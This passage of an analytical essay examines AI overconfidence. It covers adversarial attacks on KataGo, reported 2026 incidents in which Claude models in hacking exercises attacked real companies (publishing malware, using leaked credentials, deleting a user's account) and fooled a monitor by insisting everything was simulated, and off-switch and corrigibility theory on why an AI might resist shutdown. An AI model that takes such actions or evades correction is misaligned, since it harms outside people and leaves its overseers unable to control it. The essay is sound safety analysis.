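| May 2024, with positions from later attacks added | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 42% | 65,536 |
| New program with a different kind of neural network | 78% | 65,536 |

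Each round of training worked against the attacks used in it, and Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute. But none of the defences they tested withstood newly trained attackers. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which human players can easily learn to avoid. One quite different attack got the December 2023 version to give away two stones for no good reason, and won 91% of games at 512 search steps.

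The defences did make attacks harder. According to *Beyond the Board*, the attacker that beat the December 2023 version 65% of the time won only 27% of games when KataGo searched 16 times as much. After the nine rounds of training, a fresh attacker won 81% of games at 512 steps but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe. That seems possible for Go, where the rules limit what an attacker can do, but an agent on the open internet can encounter many more kinds of surprise.

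### Attacks on real companies during simulated exercises

In 2026 several of Anthropic's Claude models dismissed the possibility that the computers they were attacking were real. Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills with "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which a model must break into a fictional company's computer and retrieve secret information. The instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents, covering seven runs.

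| Model | What it did | How it described its targets |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Simulated |
| An internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's system after its own target shut down | Part of a replica of the internet, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
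| Claude Opus 4.7 | Downloaded user data and deleted a user's account at a company that shared its fictional target's name | Real, but part of the exercise |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside computer and read someone's personal information | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which a model might have reached the internet and found six in which a model had broken into real systems. The models' assumption that they were in a simulation was usually right, so it had the same weakness as KataGo's estimate, although no adversary had set up these situations. Many of Anthropic's training tasks are also simulations, and Anthropic suspects that this biases models towards assuming they are in one whenever they are unsure.

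An attacker could try to exploit this by telling a model that a real target is part of an exercise. In these incidents, a false statement about internet access unintentionally helped mislead the models. The models ran without the safeguards in Anthropic's released products. Anthropic says those safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely.

### What Mythos 5 believed

At first Anthropic took the models' explanations at face value. In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) said that the models had acted on a false belief, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (a fault in the models' own conduct). In August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) added motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task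 to the explanation. By September Anthropic had concluded that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

To publish its software, Mythos 5 needed an account on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Early on, it saw signs that the site was real and wrote that a real attack would be "NOT okay". It then decided that the site was simulated, partly because it did not recognise the genuine security certificates and partly because the computers' clocks showed 2026. When security companies' scanners installed its software, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

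To test whether Mythos 5 could have read the evidence correctly, Anthropic showed each piece to fresh copies of the model, without the rest of the run. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled only 1% that way. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and did not address whether the system was real for the other 27%.

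Anthropic also paused the recorded run at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model decided to publish the software, it answered that they might about 88% of the time. That share fell to about 15% within 200 actions and was close to zero by the time the model published. The model admitted possible harm 27% of the time, up from 13%, when Anthropic described the question as a private note that the operators would not read.

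These experiments show that Mythos 5 could recognise the evidence and that its stated certainty depended on more than the evidence. Asking about each clue separately would have missed the problem. The experiments don't show that the model secretly knew the truth. Anthropic's tools for interpreting the model's internal activity found a sign of "this is real" in 19% of the actions the model had described as simulated, but those tools can produce made-up explanations, and Anthropic calls the results inconclusive. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

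### Whether it would have stopped if it had been less certain

Mythos 5 may instead have been mainly reckless, pursuing the flag with little regard for whether the targets were real. The probabilities it gave support this reading. When Anthropic asked how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5%. When asked why it was going ahead, it lowered the figure to 1% or 2% at most. It added that registering a throwaway account, the step it was taking, did no harm in itself, and that it would stop if it met what looked like a genuine identity check.

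Even a 1% chance of error was far too high for the plan as a whole. At that level, an action is worth taking only if the harm from being wrong is less than 99 times the benefit of being right. The benefit here was solving one exercise, and the possible harm was an attack on anyone who installed the software. In similar conversations where the model gave some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model switched to complete certainty 56% of the time and stopped or scaled back its plans only 7% of the time.

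Anthropic tested the two readings by replaying the run from just before the model committed to its plan, with extra evidence that the internet was real. The model then said that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11% without the evidence. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as without the evidence. It stopped publishing the software by the original route only when told plainly that it was connected to a live computer on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the software in 22% of replays.

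The results fit an agent that refrains only when it is nearly certain of doing harm, when it should refrain at even a small chance of it. A false belief alone would not explain why the model didn't hold back more often once it said that the target might be real, and complete indifference to harm would not explain why the plain statement made a difference. An agent that requires near certainty will continue if it has even a little doubt about whether its target is real, and biased reasoning can create that doubt.

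Habit may also have contributed. A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier. All these figures warrant some caution because Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the answers, and the replays began partway through a run that was already going wrong.

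The other models behaved differently. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong answer. When Anthropic inserted a statement that the target was real into the model's reasoning, it stopped every time, so its beliefs did affect its actions. But when Anthropic reran the model from the point where it had originally stopped, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. When the instructions let it give up without a penalty, it always abandoned the task soon after losing its target. Letting an agent give up without a penalty can therefore prevent harm even when its beliefs are unreliable.

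Opus 4.7 was instead too certain that it had permission to access the system. It told Anthropic that it had permission in 75% of its answers, and that the company was real in 89%. Evidence that the company was real hardly changed its behaviour. When Anthropic added a notice saying that access was forbidden, the share of replays in which the model acted against the company fell from 69% to 23%, and a direct instruction stopped it completely. The model had almost never considered whether it had permission, but whenever Anthropic asked who had given it permission, it admitted that it had none.

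### Tests with the internet switched on deliberately

The UK's AI Security Institute gave models internet access on purpose in its tests, so a configuration error cannot explain what happened there. It ran one hacking exercise 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 such actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

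XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that the model used false identities to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that when the incident became public, the researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that its actions were real, or how far it thought the scenario was fictional.

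Simulations can't easily settle the matter. In Anthropic's simulated version of these situations, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model seemed to treat the situation as at least partly fake, which it was. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being tested.

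### Safeguards that the agent's certainty can defeat

An agent's certainty can also mislead the systems that monitor it. When Anthropic ran one of its AI monitors on the record of the Mythos 5 incident, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the model's reasoning and left only its actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

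Another safeguard checks each action before an agent can carry it out. It would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's, but only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because its attack looked much like an ordinary exercise.

Cutting the test computers off from the internet, like capping stakes or setting hard limits on a trading agent, works even when the agent is confidently wrong, because it doesn't require anyone to judge what the model believes. Anthropic thinks it would have prevented all four incidents. But Anthropic and the company that built the exercises assumed the computers were already cut off, and neither checked every possible connection before the tests began.

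## Whether certainty blocks correction, and whether capable agents outgrow it

Cutting off an agent's internet access prevents only the harms that need a connection. To prevent other harms, someone has to notice what the agent is about to do and stop it, and the agent has to let them. An agent that is certain its plan is good may see no reason to let anyone stop it. How much this matters depends partly on whether agents capable enough to be dangerous would still be overconfident.

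### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies when a robot would let a human switch it off. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is uncertain what that is. It can take a planned action at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or switch it off. Acting at once includes any way of bypassing the human, such as disabling the switch.

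Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot waits and the human knows whether the action is good, the human will allow it only if it is good, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 on average.

| Robot's credence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Advantage of waiting |
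|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.999 | 9.98 | 9.99 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 |

The advantage of waiting for the human over acting at once is the probability that the action is bad multiplied by the harm the human would prevent. If that harm were 10,000 instead of 10, the expected gain from waiting would be 10 for a robot with a credence of 0.999 that the action is good, but zero for a robot with a credence of 1, however large the harm.

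Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting for the human's decision is never worse for the robot than the alternatives. Waiting is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. So even a nearly certain robot will wait, provided waiting has no drawback of its own. It waits because the human's choice is evidence of whether the action is good. If lightning tripped the switch instead, and was equally likely to strike whether the action was good or bad, the robot would have no reason to leave the switch working.

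Asking usually has some drawback, though. At a credence of 0.999, the robot will act without asking if asking would reduce its payoff by more than 0.01. *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* gives the example of a household robot that asks whether to shut off before it picks up a mug or rinses a plate. Nobody would want such a robot, so it makes sense for robots to act without permission sometimes. This becomes a problem when the robot's confidence is unjustified. If the action is really good only 95% of the time, waiting is worth 0.5 more than acting, but the robot will still act without asking to avoid any reduction above 0.01.

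### Deferring to people who make mistakes

A car driving a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. To see how human error changes the game, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot's credence that the action is good is *p*, waiting is worth 10(*p* − *e*) and acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1). Waiting beats acting only if

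1 − *p* > *e*,

which means that the robot thinks it is more likely to be wrong than the human is. With a 10% error rate, a robot at 0.6 still waits, because waiting is worth 5 and acting is worth 2. A robot at 0.95 acts, because waiting is worth 8.5 and acting is worth 9. A robot at 1 never waits for anyone fallible. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same conclusion in a version where the human first sends the robot a signal about their preferences: if the human is not fully rational, the robot must be uncertain or it will disable its switch.

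Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also let the action's value vary continuously and model the robot's beliefs about it as a bell curve. If the curve is centred on 2 and the human makes no mistakes, then by their formula the advantage of waiting is about 3.1 when the standard deviation is 10, 0.17 when it is 2, and 0.000004 when it is 0.5. The incentive to defer therefore shrinks much faster than the robot's uncertainty.

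Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that making the robot extremely unsure of everything makes it less useful, because a robot that doesn't know what people want can't pick a good action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from. In their simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so calibration is better than extra doubt for usefulness as well as for safe deference.

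### When the robot's model is wrong

All this assumes that the robot has a sound model of what people want. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows what can happen if it doesn't. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game, in which a robot learns what a human wants from the human's behaviour.)

In Carey's example, a robot can choose a safe option worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50. Only the human knows which, and the two are equally likely. There is also a 10% chance that a programmer has made a sign error that makes the robot count the −50 as +54. A robot with the error always takes the risky option, whatever the human orders, because it expects to get 2 or 54. In 5% of cases, the robot has the error and the risky option is worth −50, which lowers the average result by 0.05 × 50 = 2.5. Even if everything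 else goes perfectly, the average result is −1.05.

Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides for itself whether to obey it, since the faulty robot still expects 54 from carrying on. If the programmers instead hard-code obedience to the switch, the human can get an average of at least 0.9. The loss returns if the robot finds a way around the switch. Rewarding it for shutting down makes a working robot shut down too. Making it indifferent to shutdown works only if avoiding the switch leaves it worse off, and even a tiny gain from avoiding it brings the problem back.

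Carey notes that a wrong prior can do the same damage as a sign error. Suppose a robot believes that people give the wrong order 1% of the time, and someone orders it to stop. To the robot, the order is 99 times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good. In the ±10 game, the robot obeys once it thinks the action is more likely to be bad than good.

| Starting credence that the action is bad | After one order to stop | After two independent orders |
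|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 67% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% | 91% |
| 1 in a million | 0.01% | 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The robot that starts at 1 in a million needs four such orders. The robot that starts at 0 ignores any number of them, because conditioning on evidence can't raise a probability of 0. In practice, orders from people in the same control room are not independent, so repeating them would move the robot less than in the table.

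Checking the robot's model in advance may not catch the fault. Carey considers a robot that follows orders during a trial period and then acts on its own only if it predicted those orders accurately. If it can't tell a good action from a bad one, it will seem to predict perfectly and may then choose the bad one every time. If the good action was shutting down, it will never obey a shutdown order again. Carey therefore wants a small, separately verified program that can override the rest of the robot. That seems right, because an off switch is most useful when something else has already gone wrong.

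### Deference after the robot has learned

A robot with a sound prior may also stop deferring. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information in their game. With other sources, it might disable its off switch, get the information elsewhere, and then decide. The robot may also stay on if the game is longer. In the 100-round version in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, a robot ordered to shut off after its first proposal learns only that this action was bad, so it prefers to skip a turn and propose something else. Letting the human say "wait" as well as "shut off" fixes this, because "shut off" then means that no other action is worth proposing either.

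Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* develops the objection, which comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's side of the debate. Suppose an AI gives equal credence to two accounts of what people want, and believes that people know which is right. It might value its options like this, on a scale where 100 is ideal:

| Plan | Average value to the AI |
|---|---|
| Compromise between the two accounts | 40 |
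| Shut down and let people pursue the right one | 70 |
| Avoid shutdown, learn which is right by watching people, then pursue it | 95 |

If the agent had only the first two plans, it would shut down. But it rates the third plan higher, because it expects to pursue the right goal more effectively than people would. It can foresee this before it has learned anything, so it has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

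According to Arbital, keeping the AI from learning does not solve the problem. The AI defers to people only because it thinks their behaviour reflects the right account, and if their behaviour does reflect it, the AI can learn it by watching them.

How dangerous this is depends on what the AI ends up believing. If it correctly learns what people want, little is lost when it stops deferring. The danger arises when its model of what people want leaves out the truth. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes a hypothetical AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. It is unsure of the colour and willing to learn more about it, but it has never considered that people might not want the paperclips. Because an agent can be uncertain about many things and still give no probability to the mistake that people need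 to correct, Yudkowsky's objection is most alarming in combination with Carey's.

Arbital would reply that nobody knows how to write a model that is sure to include the truth. *The Veto Variable* (2026) reports a more hopeful view from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks an agent that starts out roughly willing to accept correction will tend to correct its own remaining faults. It adds that no result has settled the matter.

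Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* proposes a design that doesn't rely on doubt, so, like a stake cap, it protects people even when the agent is sure it is right. The agent's utility function has a separate term for deference, along with terms for keeping the off switch accessible, telling the truth and limiting side effects. These terms take strict priority over the task, so no reward for finishing it can outweigh them. Nayebi proves that such an agent accepts correction in a version of the off-switch game where neither player sees everything. But the agent still has to recognise a genuine order, and some models in 2026 mistook real organisations for parts of an exercise.

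### Whether capable agents correct themselves

Some AI safety researchers think overconfidence is a temporary flaw that any really dangerous system will have outgrown. An agent that keeps track of its forecasts can notice that the things it calls 90% likely happen only 70% of the time, and can easily lower its confidence. If it is overconfident in every domain, it will have plenty of chances to notice.

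These optimists add that dangerous projects are hard. An AI of roughly human ability would probably have to build something more capable than itself to endanger the whole world. That takes a long series of judgements about which ideas to pursue, and an agent that always overrated its ideas would waste much of its effort on bad ones. An overconfident AI with bad intentions would also tend to act too early and fail, which would warn everyone else.

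Other researchers reply that the agent may get little feedback on the questions that matter most. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that each of ten projects is safe, but each has a 10% chance of going badly wrong. There is a 35% chance that all ten go well, which would seem to support the agent's confidence. If one goes wrong, the agent may learn of its error too late. The same agent could be well calibrated about computer code, which it can test in seconds, but far too sure that its successor will share its goals.

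On this view, early systems could do harm without bad intentions. A company might ask an AI whether the next model is safe and receive a confident wrong answer. The company might even have caused the error. If the AI kept reporting, correctly, that it couldn't make the next model safe, developers in a hurry might find this inconvenient and train it to be less hesitant.

I think the optimists are right about errors that are large, frequent and easy to check. In the earlier example, 30 forecasts are usually enough to reveal that a forecaster says 1% when it should say 10%. Their argument is much weaker for judgements that an agent makes once, or whose results take years to appear. They could call errors in these judgements ordinary ignorance rather than systematic overconfidence, and that may be the better name, but an agent that is wrongly sure its successor is safe does the same damage either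 way.

Correcting overconfidence also depends on which judgment an agent learns to trust less. The forecasting agent that found the right argument but gave it too little weight would have moved even further from the truth if it had learned to trust its arguments less. It would have done better if it had learned to trust its final number less and so moved its 8% forecast towards 50%. FutureSearch could not rule out the same underweighting in agents running on GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

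### Training for calibration

Developers can also train models to give better probabilities. Levy (2025) used proper scoring rules to reward small language models for their forecasts in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*. In the main experiment, the models received a short summary of relevant news and forecast the 512 most heavily traded yes-or-no questions on Polymarket. The closer a forecast was to the market price, the higher the reward. After training, a 1.5-billion-parameter model came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much larger model.

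Levy used prices because single outcomes are a noisy guide to probabilities. A forecaster that gives a one-sixth chance of rolling a 6 is right, but one that gives it no chance will score better on five rolls out of six. To test how much this noise matters, Levy trained a model on school maths problems whose answers lay between 25 and 75. In one version, the reward replaced each correct answer with a random 0 or 100, using the answer as the percentage chance of drawing 100. The model learned almost as well from one set of random draws as it did from the correct answers, but from another set it learned little more than how to format its replies.

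Rare events make this worse, and the training method can add its own bias. In the method Levy used, the model answers each question many times. The program then subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the spread of the group's rewards. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%, and half the answers say 1% while the other half say 0.1%. If the reward depends on the outcome, the lower answer scores slightly better when the event doesn't happen and much worse when it does. Under a proper scoring rule, that one large penalty outweighs the 99 small gains. Dividing by the spread makes the penalty and the gains the same size, so training pushes the model towards 0.1% in 99 cases out of 100. A developer could therefore use a proper scoring rule and still teach the model to be too certain about unlikely events. Rewarding closeness to a market price of 1 cent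 avoids this, because the 1% answer then gets the higher reward every time.

But there is no market price for whether an agent's own plan is safe. Levy's main experiment used Polymarket questions for both training and evaluation, so the improvement might not carry over to an agent's judgement of its own work. The consistency tests are discouraging too, because the forecaster Paleka and colleagues repaired did not reliably improve on rules the repair didn't cover.

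Forecasters can also be tested without knowing outcomes, because a forecaster that is coherent over time should not drift in a predictable direction. *Martingale Score* (He, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) measures how much language models drift this way as they reason, for example by starting at 70% on many questions and ending at 80% on average. The paper found that models commonly moved further in the direction they already leaned, whether they were forecasting events, reviewing academic papers or answering questions about values.

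This counts against the hope that an agent will cure its overconfidence just by thinking longer. It also helps the optimists, because a developer could look for the drift even where feedback is scarce. Like other tests of coherence, though, checking for drift cannot detect an agent that gives an event a probability of 0 and never changes it.

### What would change either side's mind

Researchers could test this dispute by asking agents how likely their own work is to contain a serious flaw. They could train the agents on tasks with quick answers, such as passing software tests, and then test them on slower, harder ones, such as judging the safety of another model in which the researchers have secretly planted faults.

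Optimists should change their minds if increasingly capable agents stay overconfident on harder tasks even after seeing their own record on easier ones. Pessimists should change theirs if good calibration on easier tasks carries over to harder ones, and if agents act on their doubts by asking for help or stopping. Testing either outcome would require many examples, because a few dozen planted faults could reveal only gross overconfidence, and no practical number could check a claimed probability of one in a million.
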